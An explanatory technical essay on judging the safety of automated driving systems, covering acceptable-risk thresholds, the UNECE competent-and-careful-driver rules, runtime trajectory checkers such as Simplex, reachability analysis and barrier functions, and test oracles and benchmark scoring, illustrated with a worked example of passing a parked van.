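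A non-deterministic planner may return Plan B because it never generated Plan A in that run. In that case it did not reject a known alternative, though the developers may still be at fault if generating a few more candidates would have taken little computation. If the planner did generate Plan A but chose Plan B to save 2 seconds, the selection rule is at fault. The car drives the same path in both cases, so an investigator needs a record of the rejected candidates to tell them apart. The planner's risk estimates also contain errors, and a difference in estimated risk smaller than those errors is not a good reason to prefer either plan.

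ALARP normally applies to design measures, and the selection rule is one, even though a single pass around a van may seem too small a matter for it. In a fleet that meets a million parked vans a year, consistently choosing Plan A over Plan B would avoid about 2,000 emergency stops.

Koopman and Widen give an example inspired by a robotaxi crash in California. At night, an automated car started to turn across the path of a speeding vehicle, expecting that vehicle to turn as its lane markings required. The vehicle went straight instead, the automated car stopped in front of it, and they collided. Koopman and Widen argue that the automated car could have waited for the vehicle to pass, probably with only a short delay because there was so little traffic. The other driver's speeding does not justify the decision to turn.

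### Deploy early or wait

The claim that refusing an ADS would cost lives owes much to an older model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its scenarios for the United States:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
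| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-deployment scenario, autonomous cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about travel, sales and improvement. Early deployment saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

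In the model from RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), very little of the benefit comes from automated cars being 10% safer than human drivers at first. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so if automated cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. The rest of the benefit has to come from better software and more automated cars. The model assumes that wider use makes the software improve faster, but *Enemy of Good* calls the forces behind such projections deeply uncertain.

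The same reasoning could justify releasing cars that are 10% more dangerous than human drivers, which would cause about 185 additional deaths a year, if the cars improved fast enough. Koopman and Widen object to this kind of trade-off because people on the road today would bear the risk while the benefit went to others later, if it came at all. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said this had not influenced the work.

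Neither scenario has happened. No company put fully self-driving cars on general sale in 2020. Waymo instead ran a limited taxi fleet, and its reported rates of serious crashes are far below those of human drivers. A developer can apparently far exceed a 10% improvement without selling cars to everyone, which weakens the case for a low starting threshold. But Waymo built its record on public roads, so that record does not support keeping cars off the road until they are nearly perfect either.

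Cars could also become safer without an ADS. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car safer but its automated driver cancels part of the gain. Comparing the new car with older cars would hide that loss. In the imaginary city, if human drivers with the same emergency braking would kill 7 people a year instead of 10, the ADS would save 2 lives a year, not 5.

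The ADS would also benefit people who cannot drive, who might not be able to travel at all without it. But more travel also means more exposure to crashes, and Koopman argues for counting deaths per person as well as per mile. If cheap rides raised the fleet's mileage to 2.2 billion miles a year, then at 5 deaths per billion miles it would kill 11 people a year, one more than human drivers killed before.

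### What a good average can hide

Several of the thresholds compare totals or averages. Koopman and Widen accept a positive risk balance as necessary but give several reasons why it is not enough.

An ADS can move risk from one group to another. The researcher Goodall gives an example in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves a net 900 lives, but the pedestrians are worse off and did not choose the technology. IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from Japan, compares two fleets with 94 deaths each. One kills 10 occupants and 84 people outside, and the other kills 1 occupant and 93 people outside. Buyers might well prefer the second, but the first is fairer because the people outside did not create the danger.

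A European Commission ethics report recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk. Taken strictly, this could mean refusing Goodall's car and losing 900 lives. The best reply is that a company can often fix the problem without choosing between groups, as the imaginary fleet could by slowing down beside buses. If no fix exists, a better average does not resolve the conflict. A regulator that checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should also expect one to look worse off by chance even if none is.

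Automated cars could also cause new kinds of crash. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Koopman and Widen point out that one faulty update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could affect hundreds of cars at once. A good safety record is weak evidence that such an event won't happen. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) adds that automated cars may get into situations that data on human driving doesn't reflect, because they drive differently from people.

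A good average safety record can also hide recklessness, such as an automated car running a red light and killing someone on a crossing. Courts judge a human driver on the facts of the case, and decades of safe driving do not excuse drunk driving. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers, with the manufacturer responsible. In crash statistics, they would also count crashes where the automated car is not legally at fault, such as when other drivers keep hitting a robotaxi from behind because it brakes unexpectedly.

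Koopman draws on Simon's satisficing and proposes treating acceptable safety as a set of separate constraints. Among other requirements, the ADS must be no worse than human drivers on average, must not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group, must have no defect that would lead to a recall, and must not drive in ways that could lose a human driver their licence. Exceeding one constraint does not make up for failing another. Once the ADS meets them all, further improvement is welcome but is no reason to delay deployment. However, somebody still has to set each threshold, and a long enough list could block a system that would save many lives.

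### The competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules combine two of the six principles: manufacturers must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and the ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

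The second requirement can be read in two ways. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance on it that the UK proposed in May 2026 and a fuller proposal from a July meeting. Under a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares the ADS with a defined driver or with data on a population of drivers. Under a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer presumably identifies what a competent and careful driver would do and shows that the ADS does it. According to the UNECE summary of the July text, neither approach is presumed better and manufacturers can combine them, but they should explain how they apply the concept. The guidance was still a draft in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists March 2027 for its possible adoption.

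The two readings can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a child steps out from behind a stopped bus, 10 m ahead of an automated car travelling at 40 km/h. A reference driver who starts at the same speed and takes 0.75 seconds to react covers 8.3 m before braking, then needs another 8.8 m to stop at 7 m/s². That driver hits the child too, so the ADS passes the comparison. Under a behaviour-based assessment, the ADS could fail for driving past the bus at 40 km/h, since the same driver travelling at 20 km/h would stop in 6.4 m. A reference-driver test can avoid this problem if the reference driver also chooses the approach speed.

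Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected to the draft rules in February. It called comparison with a human driver a sound general concept but insufficient by itself, because manufacturers and the US regulator need objective criteria to judge whether a car meets that standard. It also warned that without independent assessment, only the manufacturer would decide whether its ADS is safe enough.

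The carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly complained that the requirement "lacks objective measurement criteria". This agreement is significant because the two groups want different things in other respects. The later guidance addresses their complaint only in part. It describes ways to apply the standard, but its published summaries do not set a number that an ADS must reach.

Supporters of an open standard usually argue that fixed numbers suit some roads and designs badly, and that a manufacturer can tune a car to pass them. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. But a regulation can combine fixed numbers with an open standard. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping reproduced by Lexploria, sets minimum following distances, such as 20.8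 m at 50 km/h. For certain conditions that its specific provisions do not cover, it uses the standard of a competent and careful driver.

An automated car that is only as safe as a careful driver may not satisfy the public. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted less strict ones. This is good evidence against relaxing the rules for automated cars, but weaker evidence for any particular crash rate, because people can want tougher tests or closer supervision without having a specific rate in mind.

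## Checking each trajectory while the car drives

A fleet cannot match a careful driver if its planner sometimes returns Plan C and the cars drive it. Developers can guard against this by putting a second component, the checker, between the planner and the controller. In this doer/checker design, the planner proposes trajectories, and the checker accepts, corrects or rejects each one before the car follows it.

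### The Simplex architecture

The idea goes back to factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let plants install new control programs without risking a shutdown or an accident. Their Simplex architecture runs the new, complex controller alongside a simple, trusted safety controller, which can take over if the new one makes a mistake. To demonstrate it, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

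Fault-tolerant systems of the time usually ran copies of one program and took a majority vote on the outputs. Sha and colleagues instead used what they called analytic redundancy, which allowed two controllers to give different outputs as long as both met the requirements. A checker for a non-deterministic planner must also allow different outputs, since Plans A and B differ and both are acceptable.

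The checker can be simpler than the planner because checking a solution usually takes much less work than finding one. The planner may have to search many ways of going before or after other road users, while the checker only has to test the one the planner proposes. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, bases its "certified control" design for self-driving cars on this difference.

A simple checker is also easier to develop to a strict standard. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes a supervisor built to ASIL D, the strictest level in the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, to monitor a planner that isn't built to any such level. This works only if the planner cannot override the checker. If developers let it override the checker's rejection of a tight gap, a fault in the planner could let Plan C through, so the planner would have to be developed as strictly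 as the checker.

In the original design, engineers also had to prove in advance that the backup controller was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. The backup can then even be a neural network, because the system checks its output too.

### One cycle

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a checker that goes through roughly these steps in every planning cycle:

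1. It receives the planner's candidate trajectories and a list of nearby road users.
2. It calculates where each road user could be over the next few seconds.
3. It keeps the first part of each candidate and attaches a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the shoulder.
4. It tests each combined trajectory against all the positions calculated in step 2.
5. It sends the best surviving trajectory, according to a cost function, to the controller.
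6. If none survives, the car continues on the last accepted trajectory, which ends in its own fallback.

The whole calculation took 14 milliseconds in a city scene and 16 on a motorway. Step 4 concerns collisions, but a developer can add other hard limits, such as clearance. To satisfy ALARP, the cost function in step 5 has to include risk.

A new trajectory and its verified fallback must be ready before the car reaches the point where the old fallback begins. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff place that point as late as possible and call the time remaining until the car reaches it the "time-to-react".

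Suppose the automated car is 20 m behind the van and moving at 5 m/s. Its fallback is to brake at 2.5 m/s², which takes 5 m. It must stop 5 m short of the van, so braking has to start 10 m from the van, 2 seconds from now. At ten cycles a second, the planner has about 20 chances to propose an acceptable trajectory. If a check takes 40 milliseconds, the last useful check has to start 1.96 seconds from now.

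Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a verified plan. The car starts at a standstill, which they treat as safe. In each later cycle, it either receives a new verified trajectory or continues on the old one, whose fallback ends in a safe state. The old fallback stays valid because the checker already accounted for everything other road users might legally do. Pek and colleagues also store the fallback in a separate, redundant memory so the car can still follow it if the main computer fails.

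### Rule formulas, reachable sets and barrier functions

The quickest way to check a trajectory is to put its positions and speeds into rule formulas. If *g*(*t*) is the gap to the car in front and *d*(*t*) is the minimum from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula, the trajectory passes if

*g*(*t*) − *d*(*t*) ≥ 0 at every time *t* in the plan

Such formulas are easy to explain to a regulator, but they cover only the situations someone has written a formula for. Pek and Althoff also object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, which they may not do.

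A reachable set contains every state that a road user could get into by a given time, and the matching occupancy set contains every point on the road that the user could then cover. Let *O*₁(*t*) be the occupancy set of the automated car, including possible steering and sensor errors, and *O*₂(*t*) that of everyone else. The trajectory passes if

*O*₁(*t*) ∩ *O*₂(*t*) = ∅ for every *t* up to the end of the fallback

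In words, the two sets never overlap. Suppose the automated car needs the oncoming lane for the next 4 seconds, and an oncoming car is 50 m from the point where the automated car would return to its own lane. A planner might predict that the other driver will slow to an average of 10 m/s and cover 40 m, leaving 10 m to spare. But the other driver could continue at 14 m/s and cover 56 m, so the sets overlap and the checker rejects the plan.

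These sets grow quickly. A car that may hold 14 m/s or brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere in a 4 m stretch after 1 second, and anywhere in a stretch of about 44 m after 4 seconds. Over a long plan, the sets could block the whole road. Pek and colleagues therefore check only the first part of a plan plus its fallback, and they limit the sets by assuming that vehicles obey certain rules, such as not reversing and not changing into a lane that runs the other way. If a driver breaks a rule, the checker drops that assumption for that driver.

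Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested reachable sets in drives with an automated car in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. The best-known later demonstration is a 2020 article by Pek, Manzinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), summarised in TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020). Their software calculated every legal movement of each road user for the next three to six seconds. To make this fast enough, they used simplified models of road users that can move more freely than real ones, so the reachable sets still include everything a real road user could do. Althoff reported that the software prevented accidents without making the driving worse in simulations based on data from drives in Munich.

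Control barrier functions correct a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Engineers choose a function *h* of the car's state that is zero or more whenever the car is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. The filter then requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. The car may use up its margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks, so *h* never falls below zero. Among all commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's.

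For the van, let *h* be the distance to its rear minus 5 m, and let *α* be 0.5 per second. Driving towards the van at speed *v* reduces *h* at rate *v*, so the inequality becomes *v* ≤ 0.5*h*. The car may drive at up to 5 m/s when it is 15 m from the van, but only 2 m/s at 9 m. If the planner outputs 5 m/s at 9 m, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s. A car that had followed the limit from 15 m would already have slowed to 2 m/s by then, and would never have to brake harder than 2.5 m/s².

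*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies such a filter inside a diffusion planner, at every step that refines noise into a trajectory. The filter changes the car's speed but not its steering, so that the car stays on a path like those in the planner's training data. Ku and Lyu prove that some speed always satisfies the inequality, because a speed of zero does. The proof assumes the filter can set the speed freely, but a real car needs time and distance to stop.

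### The van at the checker

If the planner proposes all four plans at once, the checker rejects Plan C for insufficient clearance. Plans A and B pass, and the car drives whichever ranks higher under the selection rule. Plan D also passes at first. The ADS can catch it only by tracking how long the road has been clear, which it cannot do by checking one trajectory at a time.

Suppose the planner proposes only Plan C in one cycle. The checker rejects it, and the car continues on its last verified trajectory, which has up to 2 seconds left. If random sampling produces Plan C only 5 times in 100, the planner will probably propose Plan A or B in the next cycle, and the passengers will notice nothing.

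But if the planner has misjudged the van's width, it will propose Plan C every time. After 2 seconds the fallback begins, and the car stops 5 m behind the van and stays there, so the checker has turned Plan C into Plan D. A filter that adjusts only speed would have a similar result, because slowing down does not widen a 0.4 m gap. The car then needs a different plan or help from a person.

Braking to a stop is a suitable fallback only while the car is behind the van. Once the car is alongside, stopping would leave it in the path of oncoming traffic. The checker therefore has to verify, before the car pulls out, that the car can either finish the pass or get back behind the van, whatever legal move the oncoming driver makes.

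### What the guarantee depends on

Variation in the planner matters much less when a checker is used, because the car drives only trajectories that pass the check. Pek and Althoff tested this with a deliberately bad planner that chose random target speeds and swung the car from side to side. On a test track with two lanes and a shoulder, their BMW accelerated towards a foam dummy of a car, and the fallback stopped it just before the dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 test drives, although the traffic was simple and partly simulated.

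The guarantee is that the car will not cause a collision, whatever the planner proposes, provided that:

- the car starts in a state from which a safe manoeuvre exists;
- its sensors and perception software detect the obstacles that matter and measure them within the stated error;
- its brakes and steering respond as the vehicle model predicts;
- other road users stay within the assumptions;
- the checker itself is correct and finishes on time.

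It does not promise that nobody will hit the car, that the ride will be comfortable or that the car will arrive.

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared two planners for a simulated car on a track with random disturbances. The planner without a reachability check crashed 141 times, and the one with it crashed 26 times. In 25 of those 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge that probably no safe control existed. Lap times also improved with the check.

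A checker trained on data also needs to be verified, because the inequality protects the car only if *h* correctly separates safe states from unsafe ones. In a test in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a neural network that had learned a barrier function overrode a controller's commands whenever they looked unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

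### When planner and checker both miss the van

If the perception software fails to report the van, a checker that uses the same object list will approve a trajectory straight through it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the checker its own obstacle detector, which applies fixed geometric calculations to laser-scanner data. This detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 m, for example, it would find anything at least 0.5 m tall at 30 m. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

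They also calculate the chance of an unsafe result if the two detectors share an earlier processing step. Suppose that step fails and the planner's detector misses the van, which leads to an unsafe plan half the time. If the fault also disables the checker half the time, the chance of an unsafe result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, compared with zero if the checker were fully separate.

Bansal and colleagues do let the checker use the learned model's lane markings, so that it brakes only for obstacles in the car's lane. For an obstacle in the next lane, it only releases the accelerator. They argue that this is safe because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. That independence is questionable in their test system, TransFuser++, because one trained model produces both outputs. If the model missed the van and also put the lane boundary in the wrong place, the checker would detect the van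 but might not brake for it. Their guarantee excludes this case, along with sensor failures and obstacles moving towards the car.

### Needless rejections and repeated switching

A checker that considers every possibility will also reject plans that would have been fine. To measure how often this happens, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives through dense traffic around Munich and later checked the human driver's inputs. In the drive with the most interventions, the checker would have intervened on 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%.

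They judged slightly more than half of these interventions unjustified. Of the 54 unjustified ones, 33 happened because the software lacked the right-of-way rules, 14 because the solver failed to find a fallback that existed, and 7 because a vehicle had left the mapped area. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Most of the justified ones happened because the driver was following too closely. A learned planner might trigger the checker more or less often than this driver did.

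Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary braking by letting the planner revise a plan that fails. The checker sends back the limits that the plan broke, and the planner uses them to make a new one. The car drives the new plan if it passes and uses the fallback otherwise. In the van scene, the checker would send back the required clearance of 0.8 m, and the planner could move the path further out. This requires a planner that accepts such limits as input, which TransFuser++ does not.

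Fallbacks can be dangerous too. Ku and Lyu point out that emergency braking can be hazardous in dense traffic. The system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) looks for a recovery manoeuvre when it rejects the planner's proposals, and brakes if it finds no acceptable trajectory. This braking does not have to pass the check that other trajectories do, so it lacks the assurance of a fallback verified in advance.

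A car can also switch back and forth between planner and fallback. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the safety controller in the traditional Simplex design kept control permanently once it had taken over. The paper added a way to hand control back. If this happens too early, the planner may repeat the rejected plan, making the car alternate between braking and accelerating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control only once the system is safe and stable, and *SL1-Simplex* (2020) sets a minimum time between switches. In a trajectory checker, such a minimum should delay only the return to the planner, because the car must always be able to start its fallback.

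A non-deterministic planner can cause similar trouble even when every plan passes. If it alternates between Plan A and Plan B from one cycle to the next, the car keeps changing how hard it brakes. Developers can prevent this by having the car keep its current plan, as long as that plan still passes, unless a new one scores better by a set amount. With a threshold of 2 points, a car that had started Plan A with a score of 9 would not switch to Plan B with a score of 8.

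### Measured effects on learned planners

Filters can greatly reduce collisions when the planner is poor. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested one on a deliberately undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four simulated scenarios. With the filter, it had no collisions in five 30-second runs of each scenario.

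Ku and Lyu's filter reduced the collision rate from 100% to 10.29% in scenes chosen because the original planner had crashed in them. Selecting scenes this way exaggerates the benefit, since a non-deterministic planner might avoid some of those crashes on a second try without the filter. The filter also improved the overall driving score on two standard sets of scenes, so it did not prevent crashes merely by making the car stop.

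*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that its method reduced the learned planner VAD's collisions from 117 to 97 on 220 simulated routes. The car also got further, with average route completion up by 15.83 percentage points, so collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62, though both rates are far too high for a real road.

The researchers then removed parts of the method and repeated the first 36 routes:

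| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Average route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10 | 3.18 | 75.2% |
| Without the reward for progress | 2 | 0.79 | 57.6% |

Removing the reward for progress prevented eight collisions, but the car finished 15 routes instead of 22. Removing only the test for overlap with obstacles raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance.

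Interventions can be measured by size as well as number. An ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest correction it can at each moment, even if that leads to larger corrections later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections, which halved the average intervention effort in 100 collision-avoidance tests. The original safety inequality still applies, so a poor estimate can make the driving less smooth but does not weaken the safety guarantee.

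A check that disturbs the driving only slightly does not necessarily make it safer. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) added a clearance check to PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules. In one of 50 simulated scenarios, the gap to a pedestrian grew from 0.73 m to 1.12 m and the score did not drop. Across all 50, most of the differences in clearance were too uncertain to show a gain. The method's statistical guarantee also did not cover these runs, in which each new plan depended on the ones before.

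*BridgeGuard* (2026), which adds a safety correction to a diffusion planner, was tested on 220 short routes, each built around one dangerous situation. It had the highest success rate of the methods compared, but still failed on almost a quarter of the routes. It evaluates safety over a half-second window, while a car at 14 m/s needs 1.75 seconds to stop even when braking at 8 m/s².

Guan and colleagues want researchers to report what triggers a checker, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress, because a checker can hide a planner's weakness. In *G2DP* (2026), for example, two diffusion planners had similar scores on a set of hard scenes after their trajectories were corrected, but the corrections had added 12.8 points to one planner's score and only 4.1 to the other's.

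## Judging pass or fail without an exact expected result

A checker in the car judges one trajectory at a time, while a tester must decide from the log of a whole run whether it passed, without a stored trajectory to compare it with. Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues (2021) give general guidance on this in *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus*, published by ISTQB, the body that certifies software testers. They accept that one test may have several valid outcomes. They suggest tolerances, such as asking whether a result is "within 2% of the optimal solution", and advise testers to repeat a test when one run is not enough to decide. They also hold that precise acceptance criteria do not work for non-deterministic systems.

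In version 2.0, from April 2026, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues ask for statistical acceptance criteria, such as a required success rate with a margin of error. For single results, they recommend agreed ranges, limits and tolerances, such as a maximum stopping distance for an automated car. Calculating a success rate still requires someone to define what counts as a pass.

### Two per cent of what?

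A tester can check a stopping distance with a tape measure, but usually doesn't know the score of the best possible plan. Suppose lower scores are better, and the best plan found in an overnight search scores 8.0 points, while the true optimum, which nobody has found, scores 7.8. A tolerance of 2% above the best known score then accepts any plan up to 8.16 points, which is 4.6% above the true optimum.

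The rule can also pass the wrong plan. With the penalty for an emergency stop set at 1,000 points, Plan A scores 9, Plan B scores 8 and Plan C scores 5, where lower is better. Plan C is the optimum, and a 2% tolerance accepts nothing above 5.1 points. The rule therefore passes Plan C, which clears the van by only 0.4 m, and fails Plans A and B, which are both acceptable. The tester could first exclude Plan C with a hard limit on clearance, but then that limit provides the safety and the percentage only sets how much delay and discomfort to accept. A fixed ceiling does the same without requiring an optimum.

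### Rules that must always hold

A tester can apply the acceptance rule, with its hard limits and cost ceiling, to a whole run as well as to a single trajectory. The tester supplies a log of every road user's movements and gets back either a pass or the name of the broken rule and the margin by which it was broken. The verdict does not depend on which manoeuvre the planner chose.

This kind of oracle misses any fault that its rules don't cover. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most test methods ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light. Priority at junctions is harder to check because the test software needs to know which lane gives way to which, and simulators often do not provide that information.

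Rules can also be too strict, as when a car has to cross the centre line to pass the van. According to *SUV* (2026), the extended version of the NAVSIM benchmark gives the planner full marks on any component where the human driver scored zero in the same scene. This excuses a sensible crossing of the line, but also a planner that repeats the human driver's mistake.

When a benchmark converts breaches of hard limits into score penalties, a planner that breaks a limit can outscore one that doesn't. Li and colleagues explain that version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian and by 0.7 for each red light run. A planner that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, while one that commits no infractions but gets stuck after 45% of the route scores 45.

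### Changing the input and comparing

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a test, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect, and runs it again. The verdict depends on whether the two results are related as they should be. Three such relations for the van are:

- If the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, the verdict stays the same.
- If the tester adds a vehicle that cannot affect the car, the car behaves as before.
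- If the oncoming car starts further away, a planner that passed the van safely still does.

Some autopilots break the first two. Li and colleagues report that autopilots have passed a test and then failed it after a rotation that left all distances and speeds unchanged. LMDrive, a research autopilot built on a language model, merged ahead of a car 35 m away, but waited when the researchers added a second car behind that one, at 45 m. Waiting is safe, so the result shows that LMDrive is inconsistent but not necessarily dangerous.

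Some tests require the output to change. *Language2Drive* (2026) gives driving models two incompatible instructions, such as to stop and to go, for the same recorded moment, with the same images and past motion of the car. A model that returns the same trajectory for both has disobeyed at least one of them. The final set has 241 such pairs.

A non-deterministic planner may violate a relation by chance, so the tester should compare verdicts over repeated runs instead of two single trajectories. The method still misses faults that affect both runs equally. For example, a planner that always leaves only 0.4 m beside the van can satisfy all three relations.

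A mistaken relation also does harm. A car that waits for an oncoming vehicle to go by waits longer if that vehicle is slower, so the relation "slower oncoming traffic never increases the delay" is wrong, even though it sounds obvious. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn in the 2026 syllabus that wrong or incomplete relations create false confidence, and recommend combining the method with others.

### Another planner, or a model driver

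Back-to-back testing runs two planners on the same scene and reports where they differ. It suits software updates, where the old version serves as the reference. If the two versions choose different but acceptable plans, comparing their trajectories raises a needless alarm, so it is better to compare clearances or pass/fail verdicts. The method misses faults that both versions share, and two models trained on the same recordings probably share many.

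A second planner can also help the tester decide whether a failure was avoidable. If the second planner gets through the scene safely, a safe response exists, but a crash is inconclusive because that planner may simply perform poorly.

A driver model is a much simpler reference, with a formula for how soon and how hard a careful driver would brake. UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, includes a driver model for situations such as another car cutting in. Waymo's model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The tester enters the speeds and distances at the moment the conflict begins, and the model calculates whether its driver would have crashed.

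For example, suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the automated car. A model driver who takes 1.2 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² closes the gap by 12 m before braking and by another 6.7 m while braking. That driver avoids a crash if the gap was at least 18.7 m. An ADS that hits a car which cut in at 25 m therefore fails, while a crash after a cut-in at 15 m counts as unavoidable. If the model driver reacts in 0.8 seconds, the limit drops to 14.7 m and the second crash becomes a failure too. (These reaction and braking values are invented for illustration.)

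A model that starts at the conflict doesn't account for how the car got there, such as by driving past a stopped bus too fast. It also doesn't apply to Plan C if the pass goes smoothly, because nobody has to brake.

### Marks from human raters

People can judge manoeuvres that no formula covers. In the 2021 syllabus, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues accept experts as a source of expected results, but warn that experts vary in competence and may disagree even when given the same information. Experts are also too slow to rate every new trajectory.

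Waymo's rater feedback score gets round the delay by reusing old ratings. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 recordings of rare events, each 20 seconds long, and produced the ratings as follows:

1. A rater watches the recording and marks the earliest moment at which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
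3. The rater picks three. At least one must be appropriate, and the others should represent different and possibly worse behaviour.
4. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient progress. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide.

The best of the three always gets at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. But a good mark doesn't guarantee that a trajectory stays within every hard limit. Under these deductions, a trajectory whose only fault is a safety fault gets 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and makes poor progress.

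To score a new trajectory, the software compares its position with each rated trajectory after 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated position lies a rectangle called the trust region. At 11 m/s or more, it extends 1 m to each side and 4 m forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. At lower speeds it shrinks, to half that size below 1.4 m/s. Let *s* be the rated mark, and let *e* be the sideways or lengthwise error divided by its limit, whichever is larger. The score is

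*s* × 0.1^max(*e* − 1, 0)

The new trajectory gets the full mark inside the region and a tenth of that mark at twice the limit. The software takes the highest of the three results at each of the two times, averages those two values, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

The van example shows that an unsafe trajectory can score as well as a safe one. At 5 m/s, the region at 5 seconds extends about 1.24 m to each side. Suppose a trajectory rated 10 passes the van with 1.2 m of clearance. A new trajectory that matches it for the first 3 seconds but is 0.8 m closer to the van at 5 seconds leaves only 0.4 m and still scores 10. One that is 1.2 m closer at 5 seconds would scrape the van and also score 10.

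According to *NTR* (2026), the new trajectory instead gets the score of the nearest rated trajectory at each of the two times. If the raters had included a pass at 0.4 m and given it 8, the new trajectory would score 10 at 3 seconds and 8 at 5 seconds, for an average of 9. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, it would still score 10.

The minimum score of 4 also loses information, because a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated plans gets the same score as a plan that drives into a wall.

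Of the systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reached 8.135 in October by adjusting how much the trajectory from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 depends on the model's written explanation. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 8.110 in November without a language model.

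These averages are hard to interpret as safety results because they can hide poor scores in some scenes. For example, a planner that scored 9 in 80% of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8. To validate the score, Xu and colleagues improved a model in three steps, which included adding more cameras, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This shows that the score responds to changes that ought to help, but it doesn't show that planners with higher scores crash less.

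### Testing at the point of decision

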